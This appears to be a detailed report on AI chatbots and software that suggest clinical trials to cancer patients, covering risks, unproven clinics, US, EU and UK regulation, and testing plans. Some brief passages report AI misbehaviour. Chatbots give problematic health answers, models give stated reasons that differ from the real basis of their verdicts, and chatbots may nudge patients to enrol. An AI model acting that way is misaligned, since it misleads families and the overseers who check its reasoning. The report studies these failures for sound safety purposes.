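Severe side effects are common in early-phase cancer trials for young patients. In *Safety and outcome of children, adolescents and young adults participating in phase I/II clinical oncology trials*, 54.7% of phase 1 enrolments led to at least one severe (grade 3) event, and 27% led to a life-threatening (grade 4) event. Most of these events were abnormal blood counts. Two patients died from drug toxicity in 258 enrolments across phases 1 and 2.

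Rami and colleagues report a 9% rate of dose-limiting toxicity, which counts only the side effects that a protocol treats as reasons not to raise the dose. A chatbot that quoted 9% as the risk of serious side effects would badly mislead a family. A fairer summary for many solid tumours would be roughly a one in five chance of a response, a one in two chance of a severe side effect and a less than one in a hundred chance of dying from the treatment. The side-effect figure comes from young patients, so it is only a rough guide for someone Joan's age.

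### Families of children with a fatal brain tumour

Diffuse intrinsic pontine glioma (DIPG) is a rare childhood tumour of the brainstem, which controls breathing and heartbeat. Surgeons can't remove it, and no treatment cures it. Radiotherapy adds about three to six months of life, but most children die within a year of diagnosis, so their parents have to search for a trial quickly.

Some families don't want a trial. In *No wrong decisions in an all-wrong situation*, De Clercq, Grotzer and colleagues (2022) interviewed the parents of 14 children in Switzerland who had died of DIPG. Nine of the children had no radiotherapy or chemotherapy, and none joined a trial. Most parents found the decision painful but clear and had no regrets about it. Many still felt they had to "do something" and turned to complementary or alternative medicine.

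Crane, Haase and Hickman, in *Parental Experiences of Child Participation in a Phase I Pediatric Oncology Clinical Trial*, interviewed 11 parents who had instead enrolled their children, who had various cancers, in trials. One child went into full remission and another died unexpectedly during a trial. The parents felt they were running out of time, but overall they didn't regret taking part either. Both studies were small, and parents with regrets may have been less willing to be interviewed. Still, the studies suggest that a chatbot shouldn't assume that a parent who asks about DIPG wants a list of trials, or present declining treatment as giving up.

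Parents who do search often look far beyond their own hospital. *Parent values and preferences underpinning treatment decision-making in poor-prognosis childhood cancer* describes parents sharing experience on social media and looking for trials in other countries. Some crowdfund their travel. Livingstone, Servais and Wilkinson (2022) point out in *The ethics of crowdfunding in paediatric neurology* that such campaigns fund treatments ranging from clearly beneficial to useless and possibly harmful. Peterson, Wilson and colleagues report in *International medical tourism of US cancer patients for alternative cancer treatments* that, among US cancer patients seeking alternative treatments, campaigns for travel abroad raised more money than those for treatment at home.

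#### The clinic in Monterrey

From 2017, more than 60 families took children with DIPG to a clinic in Monterrey, Mexico, for an unproven treatment that delivers chemotherapy through an artery. The Anticancer Fund's *Diffuse intrinsic pontine glioma* reports a price of $20,000 to $30,000 per cycle, with a new cycle every four weeks. Six cycles, less than half a year of treatment, would cost $120,000 to $180,000.

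The clinic's doctors were not open about their methods or results. The Anticancer Fund, a cancer research charity, tried to work out the results from what parents had posted online, but stopped because this would have breached privacy and research ethics. The posts were still anecdotes, with no count of how many children had benefited. A chatbot that searches the web could find the same posts and summarise them as evidence. With a disease this rare, a child's age, home town and diagnosis might be enough to identify the family.

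In *13-year-old Maithili, a cancer patient, should never have ended up in Mexico*, Meheus describes a Belgian girl whose parents spent €400,000 on treatment in Mexico before she died. Meheus, who runs the Anticancer Fund, believes the girl would probably have qualified for a free immunotherapy trial in Belgium and France. The charity helped start that trial, so Meheus isn't a neutral source, and the column doesn't show that a place was open when the parents were looking.

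The financial loss in this case is documented, but the column doesn't show that the treatment shortened the girl's life. The case also isn't direct evidence about chatbots. A chatbot could have made things worse by repeating the clinic's claims, or helped by finding the free trial. No one seems to have published a test of whether current chatbots do either when asked a DIPG parent's question.

Most parents seem wary of such clinics. In interviews for *Application of protection motivation theory to clinical trial enrolment for pediatric chronic conditions*, most parents of children with other diseases rejected unapproved treatment abroad. One parent had accepted it after reading patients' testimonials on the website of a clinic that promised a permanent result with no risk.

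### Registered studies that charge patients

The Monterrey clinic promoted itself through social media, but other clinics register their studies on ClinicalTrials.gov. *Responsible Translation of Stem Cell Research* concludes that some do so to gain legitimacy and visibility. It describes three women with macular degeneration, an eye disease, who each paid a clinic $5,000 for a stem-cell procedure, believing they were joining a registered trial. The clinic treated both eyes at the same time, and all three women became legally blind. Doctors normally avoid treating both eyes at once because a complication can then destroy all of a patient's sight.

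A trial-matching system could recommend a study like this without making any of the usual errors. The NCT number is real, the title matches, the study is listed as recruiting, and the patient has the right disease. But a listing doesn't mean anyone has approved the science. A clinic that earns money from each participant also has a reason to write loose eligibility criteria, so a system that ranks trials by the share of criteria a patient meets could put the clinic's study above a careful trial with 20 strict criteria.

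Paying to join a clinical trial seems to be common in cell-based therapy. *Clinical use of autologous cell-based therapies in an evolving regulatory landscape* reports a survey of people treated with their own cells. Of the about 45 who said they had the treatment in a clinical trial, 41 had paid to take part. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate for all such trials.

Ethicists disagree about whether charging patients to join a trial is always wrong. Meheus considers it unethical, while King (2021), in *Paying to participate?*, says it depends. *Permitting patients to pay for participation in clinical trials* defends the idea partly because patients' money is sometimes the only way to fund a study, such as a first test of an expensive cancer drug that costs each participant €20,000. *Current and emerging global themes in the bioethics of regenerative medicine* raises the concern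 that payment changes how people see what they are getting. Someone who has paid €20,000 may find it especially hard to believe that the trial's purpose is to collect data. Charging also excludes people who can't pay.

A fee therefore doesn't prove that a study is bad, but it is a good reason for Joan's daughter to ask her mother's oncologist about the study before anyone pays. A chatbot could give that advice with every trial it suggests. The injuries to the three women are documented, but it is unknown how often chatbots suggest such studies.

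### Five chatbots on cancer and stem cells

A test published in the journal BMJ Open suggests that chatbots may be less reliable on stem cells than on cancer. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) reports that in February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok questions on five subjects. Two experts in each subject rated the answers. They called an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay person without professional guidance to ineffective treatment or harm.

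Of the 250 answers, 30% were somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* gives scores by subject, where lower is better. Cancer scored −2.12, stem cells +1.25, and nutrition, the worst, +4.35. The chatbots refused only two questions. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers, and a question like "Which trials could my mother join?" is open-ended.

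The one-in-two figure doesn't apply to ordinary conversations, because the researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation. They acknowledge that this may have inflated the rate, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. The results came out in April 2026, but the models date from February 2025 and are well out of date. The test also covered health claims in general, so it doesn't measure how often a chatbot would recommend a particular clinic.

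Newer chatbots did better on an easier subject. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, a study of questions about a wrist injury, found inaccurate or misleading statements in 8 of 44 answers, none of them potentially harmful. ChatGPT 5.5 made no such errors. Few clinics sell unproven cures for wrist injuries, so these results are weak evidence of how the same chatbots would handle questions about stem cells. Repeating the BMJ Open questions with current models would be more useful.

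### Who profits from a suggestion?

Companies that run trials have a strong financial interest in what chatbots suggest. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (Qian, 2026) cites industry estimates that a sponsor loses between $600,000 and $8 million in revenue for each day that enrolment is delayed. The true average is probably much lower, because many drugs never reach the market, but even a small fraction of that would pay for a lot of marketing.

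Consultants have started to offer audits of how AI tools describe clinical trials. In *How Visible Is Your Clinical Trial To AI?*, a column from August 2026, Jackson urges sponsors to get one. The audit would check that the AI tools' answers are accurate and don't overstate the evidence, but also whether they make people more likely to trust the trial, shortlist it or enquire about it. Jackson carries out such audits, so he has an interest in persuading sponsors to get them.

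Much of Jackson's advice would help families. In his follow-up column, *Your Trial Shows Up In AI. Now What?*, he rejects any attempt to game AI systems. He wants sponsors to publish clear, current pages about who a trial is for and what it involves, and to link them to the registry record. Better pages could fix a problem he found in one audit, where chatbots handled a trial well when he gave its name or registry number but less well when he searched by condition, as a patient would.

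Sponsors with the most money may write the most persuasive pages, which could lead a chatbot to suggest a company's trial ahead of an equally suitable university trial that has only a bare registry record. Trials without industry sponsors already stop early because of poor recruitment about twice as often as industry trials, and such suggestions could widen the gap.

Payment for referrals is a more direct conflict of interest. Some recruitment firms earn a fee for each patient they send to a trial, which gives them a reason to refer people who only might qualify. A firm that ran its own chatbot could also limit the search to its clients' trials. Joan's list might then leave out a better trial, even if every trial on it was real and open. These risks are plausible, but no published study seems to have found a chatbot favouring trials for money. Families can ask which trials a tool searches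 and who pays for it.

### The case for letting patients search

Keeping patients away from these tools would also harm some patients. Only 15% of the US cancer survivors surveyed in 2021 had discussed trials with a doctor or other provider. *Diagnostics and treatment of diffuse intrinsic pontine glioma* reports that more than half of the professionals surveyed enrolled less than a quarter of their DIPG patients in trials. Meheus argues that oncologists often mention experimental treatments only when a patient asks, which families can't do if they have never heard of a trial.

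In *Family and Physician Perspectives*, the parents of a Canadian boy with glioblastoma, another aggressive brain tumour, describe asking about trials and other treatments and being dismayed at how little research there seemed to be. Even if no trial exists, a chatbot's search might spare parents from wondering for years whether they missed one, provided the search was thorough enough to trust.

The benefit of finding a trial is real but modest. If 100 people with solid tumours joined phase 1 trials they would otherwise have missed, about 18 would have a response at recent rates, and perhaps one would die from the treatment. The harm from a false lead depends mostly on what the family does next. If Joan's daughter rings the trial site first and learns that the trial is closed, she loses an hour. If the family books flights, pays a deposit or postpones treatment before checking, they can lose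 weeks or their savings. The number of people who check before they act is unknown, but it affects the balance of benefit and harm as much as the chatbot's accuracy does.

Looking for treatment without a chatbot is also risky. Families began travelling to Monterrey in 2017, years before ChatGPT existed. If a chatbot refused to name any trials, Joan's daughter would probably go back to an ordinary search engine, where Meheus finds that registered trials rarely appear.

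## Which laws and rules apply today?

No law in the United States, the European Union or Britain seems to be written specifically for AI that suggests clinical trials. Older rules on medical devices, research ethics and privacy apply instead, and how they apply depends mostly on who runs the tool and whom it advises. They cover hospitals fairly well but general chatbots poorly, even though a family using a general chatbot has the least help in spotting a mistake. The table shows how US rules treat three products that Joan or her daughter might come across.

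| US rules | General chatbot asked for trials | Hospital prescreening system | Recruitment company's chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device rules | Unclear | Probably exempt if clinicians can check its reasons | Probably exempt if it only matches people to trials |
| Ethics board review | None | Yes, as part of a trial's recruitment plan | Yes, if it screens people for a particular trial |
| Health privacy law (HIPAA) | Usually doesn't apply | Applies | Depends on who hired the company |
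| Consumer protection law | Applies | Plays a small part | Applies |

### When is software a medical device?

FDA regulates medical devices as well as drugs. Software can be a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and the maker may then need FDA's permission to sell it. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports professionals' decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, sets out four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

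1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or gives that professional recommendations.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

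A hospital system that reads "KRAS G12D" in Joan's laboratory report probably meets the first condition, because FDA counts a single test result as medical information. A system that found the same mutation by analysing the file of genetic variants from a sequencing machine would fail it, because FDA treats such a file as a pattern.

The second condition is harder to judge. FDA expects any information that isn't about the patient to be independently verified and to omit nothing important. Registry records come from the trials' sponsors and can be out of date or incomplete. FDA's guidance includes no example of trial matching, so it is unclear whether a registry record qualifies.

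The third condition depends on the user. FDA defines a health professional as someone whom a state or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified to provide care. That includes nurses and pharmacists, but a trial coordinator may have no such credential.

For the fourth condition, FDA recommends that the software show which patient information it used, how it applied its logic and what was missing. TrialGPT's cited sentences and "not enough information" label would help it meet this recommendation, but TrialJev would have difficulty meeting it because it gives only a probability. The VERDICT team's tests showed that a model's stated reason isn't always the real basis for its verdict, so a doctor who checks that reason may not be checking what led to the verdict.

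A hospital could also argue that finding research volunteers is neither diagnosis nor treatment, so its system isn't a device and doesn't need the exemption. This argument is stronger for a tool that only sorts records for a coordinator than for one that recommends trials to Joan's oncologist as her next treatment.

#### Why the exemption leaves out patients

Congress's third and fourth conditions require the software to advise a health professional who can check that advice. Joan's daughter isn't a health professional, so a tool that advises her doesn't qualify for the exemption, however clear its explanations are. FDA states in its guidance that software that supports or provides recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device.

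Yet FDA's *Examples of Software Functions That Are NOT Medical Devices* includes apps that "help match patients with potentially appropriate clinical trials" and help them communicate with investigators. FDA classes these as patient education and doesn't regulate them. The example was already in a version of the page archived in June 2022, before ChatGPT's release, under the title *Examples of Mobile Apps That Are NOT Medical Devices*, so FDA was presumably thinking of simpler search tools.

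The two documents can be partly reconciled, because the list's patient-education category covers only software that isn't intended to aid clinical decisions, for instance by assessing a specific patient. A chatbot that lists recruiting trials for KRAS-mutated colon cancer near Joan's home easily fits this category. One that tells her a trial is a better choice than her next standard drug is recommending a treatment, and that is hard to call education. Eligibility matching falls between the two, and one conversation could include all three.

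FDA also considers what the maker intends a product to be used for. It doesn't treat general-purpose products as devices if they aren't intended for medical use, so the company behind a general chatbot can argue that its chatbot isn't a device. That argument gets weaker once the company advertises a health feature that reads medical records.

#### What changed in 2026

FDA opened a consultation on these problems on 18 August. According to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA would judge risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. FDA also asked whether tools for patients are riskier because patients are less able to judge an answer, and how to handle conversations that begin with general information and become more directive.

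None of the ideas in FDA's paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices is in force. On the page that introduces the consultation, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency explains that the paper is not even draft guidance and leaves open whether the ideas would need new legislation. Comments closed on 19 October, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that hundreds arrived. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for the tools' safety and performance, because the groups believe developers are best placed to evaluate them.

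MedTech Dive, a trade news site, reported in September that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. If so, no chatbot that families use to look for trials had gone through the FDA's device review for that purpose.

### When must an ethics board review recruitment?

In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) has to approve most research on people, including how investigators recruit them. Two sets of rules require this. The Common Rule governs research that federal agencies support, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) explains. FDA regulations cover trials of drugs and devices. A federally funded drug trial usually has to follow both.

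Under 2005 guidance from HHS, the US health department, a trial listing needs no review if it gives only basic information, such as the trial's title, purpose, protocol summary, basic eligibility criteria, sites and contact details. HHS gives ClinicalTrials.gov as an example. A website does need review if it describes a trial's risks or possible benefits, or asks for details that identify the visitor. HHS still keeps the guidance on its website as a statement of its general thinking.

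If a recruitment company's chatbot tells Joan that a KRAS trial is open at a hospital 40 miles away and gives her the phone number, it is only listing the trial. If it also says that the drug has shrunk tumours in people like her, or asks for her name and kidney results, the trial's IRB should have reviewed that content first.

FDA's *Recruiting Study Subjects* (1998) sets similar limits on listings and treats advertising aimed at patients as the start of informed consent. Such advertising must not claim that an experimental drug is safe or effective, and it shouldn't use a phrase like "new treatment" without explaining that the drug is investigational. Letters to doctors don't count as direct advertising, even when they seek study participants. FDA's advertising advice therefore covers an AI-triggered email to Joan but not the same email to her oncologist.

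The closest thing to a chatbot in FDA's 1998 document is a receptionist who reads callers screening questions from a script. FDA suggests that an IRB ask what happens to callers' details if they hang up, whether a marketing company collects the data or sells names, and whether anyone keeps the names of people who don't qualify. An IRB could ask a recruitment company the same questions today.

FDA expects an IRB to review the final copy of a printed advertisement and the final recording of a broadcast one, but a chatbot has no final copy because it writes new sentences in every conversation. An IRB can approve the chatbot's instructions and read sample conversations, but it can't approve what the chatbot will write to Joan. A company could largely avoid this problem by limiting the chatbot to approved questions and approved descriptions of the trial, though the chatbot would then be less useful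 when Joan asks something unexpected.

Compliance looks patchy even for ordinary advertisements. A guest columnist in Clinical Leader (2026) calls the 1998 document a "half-hearted regulation" and complains that many trial advertisements emphasise payment in large, bold type, which FDA advises against.

#### Screening questions and consent

The 2005 HHS guidance required consent before a website collected any information about a visitor, unless an IRB waived it. The Common Rule has since become more flexible. Its current text, quoted in Michigan State University's *MSU HRPP Manual Section 6-4-E*, lets an IRB approve screening without informed consent if the investigator gets the information by talking or writing to the person, or from existing records. So, with an IRB's approval, a chatbot could ask Joan about her earlier chemotherapy, and a hospital could search her notes, before she signs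 a consent form. New tests done only to check her eligibility still need consent first.

No IRB is responsible for a general chatbot that a family consults on its own, because no investigator has chosen it as a recruitment method. A chatbot could take a sponsor's careful, IRB-approved web page and describe the drug as "a promising new treatment for your mutation". The sponsor would break FDA's rules on promoting experimental drugs if it wrote that, but nobody reviews the chatbot's version.

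### How does privacy law treat hospitals and apps?

The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), covers hospitals, most doctors, insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them. It allows a hospital's own researchers to search its records for possible trial participants and contact them to ask for permission to use their data in a study. Under this provision, the researchers can't take the data away from the hospital.

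Kirchner, writing on the legal site JD Supra, describes a second route, a partial waiver that lets researchers identify candidates from medical records and wait until enrolment to ask for their authorisation. An IRB or a privacy board must approve the waiver. Joan's own oncologist needs neither route to discuss a trial with her.

If the hospital sends Joan's notes to an outside company's model, it generally needs a contract that binds the company to HIPAA's rules. The San Antonio team avoided the need for such a contract by running a small model on the hospital's own computers.

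HIPAA usually stops applying when Joan's daughter types the same facts into a consumer chatbot. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Includes Apps in Health Data Breach Notification Rule* (2024) explains that HIPAA generally doesn't cover health apps. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, partly fills this gap. Its health data breach rule requires companies that hold people's personal health records to notify those people and the FTC after a breach, and sometimes the media.

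The FTC widened its Health Breach Notification Rule in 2024. The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *FTC Issues Final Rule to Expand the Health Breach Notification Rule* that a company now commits a breach if it shares health data without the customer's permission, even if no hacker was involved. This includes sharing data with advertising platforms, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC Finalizes Expansion of Health Breach Notification Rule's Broad Applicability* (2024).

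The rule protects only records with identifiable information that health care providers created or received. If the daughter connects Joan's hospital records to a chatbot, the rule plausibly applies. If she types everything from memory, whether it applies may depend on whether the chatbot itself counts as an online health care service, which the 2024 changes brought under the rule. The FTC can also act against unfair or deceptive business practices in general, such as selling health data after promising to keep it private.

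The recruitment company is the most confusing case for a patient because the form could look identical whether or not HIPAA applies. If a hospital hired the company to handle its patients' data, HIPAA covers Joan's answers. If a drug company hired it, HIPAA probably doesn't, since drug companies are not usually covered, and Joan has to rely on consumer law and the company's privacy policy. Some states give more protection. Washington's My Health My Data Act, for example, requires a company to get consent before it collects more health data than it needs to provide what the customer asked for.

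### The European Union

The EU has no exemption like the American one for professional decision support. Under its Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software is a device if the maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, prognosis or treatment. Rule 11 puts software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, so an independent body has to assess it before sale. General-purpose software doesn't become a device just because a hospital uses it.

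As in the United States, much depends on a system's stated purpose. A system that only finds research candidates may have no medical purpose, but one that recommends a trial as Joan's best treatment option probably does. The European Commission proposed looser rules for classifying software in December 2025.

The AI Act of 2024 sorts AI by risk. It bans a few practices, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, requires transparency for chatbots and leaves most other software alone. AI counts as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an independent assessment. The Act also has a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency patient triage but doesn't mention recruitment for clinical trials.

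The duties start at different times:

| Part of the AI Act | Start date |
|---|---|
| Banned practices | February 2025 |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | August 2025 |
| Telling people that they are talking to an AI system | August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for AI in medical devices | August 2027 in the Act as passed; the Commission proposed in November 2025 to allow a delay until August 2028 |

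The high-risk duties for medical devices don't apply yet on either date. The chatbot duty does, but it would only require disclosing to Joan's daughter that she is talking to a machine, which she already knows.

The European Union's rules on ethics review are more explicit about recruitment than those in the United States. The Clinical Trials Regulation of 2014, which covers trials of medicines, requires sponsors to describe how they will recruit and what the first act of recruitment will be. They must also submit copies of advertisements and explain how they will handle the replies. A recruitment chatbot would seem to fall under both requirements, but the regulation was written for printed and recorded material and, like the US rules, is hard to apply to text that changes every time.

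The privacy rules differ most from the American ones. The General Data Protection Regulation applies to both hospitals and chatbot companies, which need explicit consent or another specific legal ground to process health data. A Belgian family's health data would therefore still be legally protected if the family moved from the hospital's system to a chatbot.

### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, whether the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 apply to a tool also depends on its maker's intended purpose. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, enforces these regulations. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to tools offered only in Great Britain. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. Research ethics committees review recruitment materials. Amended clinical trial regulations took effect in April 2026.

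Britain's data protection law is close to the EU's, but doctors also owe patients a duty of confidentiality. Joan's care team could search her notes for a trial. An outside research team would usually need her consent or special approval to see notes that identified her.

### What do chatbot developers promise?

Developers' terms mostly limit how users may rely on a model's output. Under OpenAI's terms, users may not treat ChatGPT's output as their only source of facts or as a substitute for professional advice. Its October 2025 usage policies also prohibit tailored medical advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. When OpenAI launched its health feature in January 2026, it promised not to train its main models on conversations in that feature.

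Under Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025, a business that uses Claude to give consumers medical guidance must have a qualified professional review the output first and must disclose that it uses AI. A trial recruitment company would probably break that policy if it let Claude tell a patient she was ineligible without that review.

These are contract terms. The companies can change them, and a patient may never learn that someone has broken them. The terms also don't guarantee that a trial named in an answer exists, is recruiting or suits the patient.

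### Failures that no rule clearly covers

**A general chatbot suggests a closed or unsuitable trial.** No IRB reviews the answer, and the chatbot's status under device law is unclear. The FTC could act against false advertising about the chatbot's accuracy, but one wrong answer is probably not a deceptive practice. Joan could sue, but she would have to prove that the answer, rather than her cancer, caused the harm.

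Hospital software that screens patients for trials can wrongly reject someone who is eligible, and nothing clearly requires the hospital to check a sample of the patients it rejected. US privacy law lets the hospital search a patient's records without telling her, and institutional review boards (IRBs) mostly review how a trial treats the people it approaches. EU data protection law restricts significant decisions made by software alone, but it is uncertain whether leaving someone off a prescreening list counts as one.

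**A model changes after approval.** FDA has asked how device makers should detect changes to another company's underlying model, but the answer would not help with a prescreening system that is exempt from device rules. An IRB could require a recruitment company to report such changes, but the US recruitment guidance dates from 1998 and 2005 and doesn't mention model changes.

Suppose a chatbot tells Joan's daughter about a registered study that charges patients. ClinicalTrials.gov can list the study without an IRB reviewing the listing, and no rule clearly requires the chatbot to warn her about the fee or explain that a listing isn't an endorsement.

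## What testing should come before and after release?

Before anyone relies on a tool that suggests trials, software should check that every trial the tool names exists and is recruiting. The other tests depend on who will use the results. A coordinator who reviews each match can catch most of the wrong ones, so the main danger is that the tool never shows her some eligible patients. When a patient's family member reads a list of trials alone, testing also has to cover what they understand and do next.

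No regulator, research group or patient organisation seems to have published a complete test plan for these tools. *Use of AI as a Research Recruitment Tool* (Rentzepis, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) says formal guidance and best practice are still limited. The plans below are therefore suggestions, as is any rule or threshold without a named source.

| What to measure | Staff prescreening with human review | Clinician trial search | Direct patient use |
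|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Rarely a problem, because the hospital chooses the trial | Whether each NCT number exists and belongs to the trial described | The same, and whether the link opens the right record |
| Recruitment status | Which cohorts are open at this hospital | Registry status that day, with phone calls to a sample of sites | The same, and whether the answer tells the user to call first |
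| Recall | Eligible patients found, including a check of rejected records | Suitable trials found, compared with an expert-built list | The same, but with users' own wording |
| Harmful false matches | Patients whom the protocol excludes for their safety | Clearly ineligible trials at the top of the list | Answers that could lead someone to delay treatment, travel or pay |
| Missing information | Whether unclear cases go to a person | Whether the tool names the missing result | Whether the tool asks for it in plain words |
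| Subgroups | Recall by age, sex, race and language | The same, plus pairs of notes that differ in one detail | The same, plus reading level |
| Understanding and next action | Whether reviewers notice the tool's errors | Whether the doctor raises the trial with the patient | What users think the answer means and what they do next |

### Staff prescreening

A hospital can start with a silent run, in which the tool reads real records but staff don't see its output. The run doesn't affect patients, and the hospital can compare the tool's list with the one staff made in the usual way.

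Checking only the patients the tool selects would miss its most serious errors, which are the eligible patients it rejects. Suppose it screens 2,000 records for a colon cancer trial and selects 100 patients, 60 of them eligible. Staff then review a random 300 of the 1,900 rejected records and find 3 more eligible patients. At that 1% rate, the tool missed about 19 eligible patients in total. Its recall, the share of eligible patients it selected, is then roughly 60 out of 79, or 76%. This estimate is very uncertain. The true number missed could plausibly be from 4 to 55, which would put recall between 52% and 94%.

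The hospital should mix the records the tool rejected with some it selected, so that the reviewers don't know which are which. It should also test the reviewers, because this plan relies on them to catch wrong matches. It could add a few deliberately wrong matches to their list and count how many they catch.

People interviewed for *Natural Language Processing in Clinical Research Recruitment* considered human oversight crucial, but fewer than two thirds of the articles in the review discussed it. The interviewees also worried that patients would lose trust if hospitals searched their records without telling them. A hospital could ask the patients it contacts how they feel about having their records searched, and count any complaints.

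### Clinician trial search

To measure recall, testers need a list of all the trials that would suit each patient. One expert can't supply it, as the Canadian navigators' incomplete searches showed. At least two people should search separately, and the testers should combine the trials they find with the tool's suggestions. Another clinician should then judge every trial without knowing who or what found it.

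The overlap between two searches gives a rough estimate of how many trials both missed. If one person finds 12 suitable trials for a patient, another finds 10, and 8 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Together they found 14, so about one is still missing. This assumes the searches are independent, but people who use the same search terms tend to miss the same trials, so the true total is probably higher.

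The Chicago tumour board's final lists contained 54 trials. TrialGPT 2.0 had found 45 of them, staff had found 17, and both had found 8, so the same formula gives an estimated total of about 96. That may be much too high, because TrialGPT and the staff may be good at finding different kinds of trial, but it suggests a third search would have been worthwhile.

If the tool does well on past cases, a small live study should come next. Vasey and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early-stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, argue for testing in stages because the effect of such a system depends on how people use it. Fang and colleagues recommend that larger live studies count the trials doctors discuss with patients, the referrals for screening and the patients who enrol.

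### Direct patient use

Researchers can begin with scripted questions, but they also need to watch lay people use the tool. Each participant could get a folder on an invented patient like Joan, containing hospital letters, a medication list and a laboratory report. Half would look for a trial with the chatbot and half would search as they normally do. The researchers would record which facts people typed in and whether the chatbot prompted them for the rest.

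Afterwards, each participant would say whether Joan has a place in this trial, whether the drug is known to work, and what they would do next. The main result would be the share who choose a safe next step, such as calling the trial site before changing Joan's treatment. Some folders should contain traps, such as a registered study that charges patients or a patient with no suitable trial.

Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in safe next steps would take about 350 people in each group. Most existing trials are much smaller. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 randomised trials of medical tools, nearly all based on language models, and found a median of 100 participants. All 23 reports on tools for clinicians fully explained how the output contributed to decisions, but only 6 of 38 on tools for patients and the public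 did.

The test should also check whether the chatbot pushes people to join. TU Braunschweig's *Can AI keep informed consent neutral* (2026) summarises five safeguards that Rudra and colleagues propose:

- Developers make neutral language the default.
- They control the model's instructions and ban wording meant to recruit people.
- Independent reviewers examine any further training of the model.
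- Ethics committees document the instructions, outputs and safeguards.
- Developers set out in advance which ways of influencing people are acceptable.

#### Would testing keep useful tools from patients?

Delaying release can cause some patients to miss trials. Over six months in Chicago, TrialGPT 2.0 found a recommended trial for 10 patients for whom staff had found none. At a similar hospital, a three-month delay might mean that about five patients miss a recommended trial. One or two of them might have enrolled, if the 28% enrolment rate from the older tumour board programme applies.

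But most of this testing doesn't have to delay release. Software can check trial numbers and status within minutes. A hospital can collect data while using a tool as a second search, with specialists reviewing every suggestion. General chatbots are already in use and can be tested without being withdrawn. The case for waiting is strongest for a new product that advises patients directly, because nobody reviews its answers. Even then, a study with invented patients needs no follow-up and could probably finish in weeks.

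### Building a dated reference set

A correct answer in June can be wrong by September because trials open and close. A reference set, meaning a collection of patient cases with agreed answers, therefore needs a date. One way to build it has five steps:

1. Clinicians write cases based on the patients they usually see, including some with missing results and some for whom no trial is suitable.
2. On a fixed date, the testers save a copy of every registry record that could be relevant, with its status and list of sites.
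3. Two people search separately for each patient, and another clinician judges the pooled trials.
4. The testers phone a sample of sites to find out how often "recruiting" is out of date.
5. They record the reasons for each answer and any disagreements, then lock the answers before running a tool.

Testing should start with the patient, whether or not a suitable trial exists. Every patient in NIH-TrialBench has a match by design, which makes recall easy to measure, but the benchmark can't show whether a tool will report that no trial suits a patient.

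The same cases can test how a tool handles missing information. Testers would run Joan's notes once in full and once without her kidney result. In the second run, a good tool would list the result as missing and keep the trial as a possibility. TrialGPT 2.0 similarly lowers its confidence when screening could normally supply a missing fact.

A trial-matching system can search the saved records, but a chatbot that searches the live web can't, so the testers should run the chatbot within a day or two of the fixed date and save the registry record of every trial it suggests. The registry gains thousands of studies a month, so the experts would also have to update the answers, perhaps every three months.

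#### Keeping the answers out of training data

A model whose training data included the answers can score well without doing any matching. This is a realistic concern, since the models in Fezzi's study recalled the NCT numbers of many finished trials. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* raises the same concern about test data in radiology, because companies train models on vast amounts of openly available data.

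The testers should publish some of the cases and keep the rest secret. They should run the secret cases only under contracts that forbid the model's developer to train on them, and never put them online, where a chatbot with web search could find them. The published files could include a unique string of characters that developers can use to filter them out of training data. For some cases, the correct answer should be a trial that first appeared in the registry after the model's last training date. The model may still have seen such a trial in training, because the sponsor may have announced it before registering it.

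#### Who judges the answers?

Expert review is often less rigorous than it sounds. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 healthcare studies in which people rated models' answers. Panels usually had five or fewer members, and researchers often made up their own scoring rules.

A small panel can still be useful if it has written rules with examples and the researchers report how often its members agreed before discussing their answers. The panel should also define a harmful match before it sees any results. For example, it could classify a wasted phone call as minor and an answer that leads Joan to stop chemotherapy as serious.

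### How many cases are enough?

A tester who checks 300 independent suggestions and finds no false NCT numbers can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%, though it could still be above zero. If the rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and a higher rate would make a clean result even less likely. After any clean result, dividing 3 by the number of suggestions checked gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

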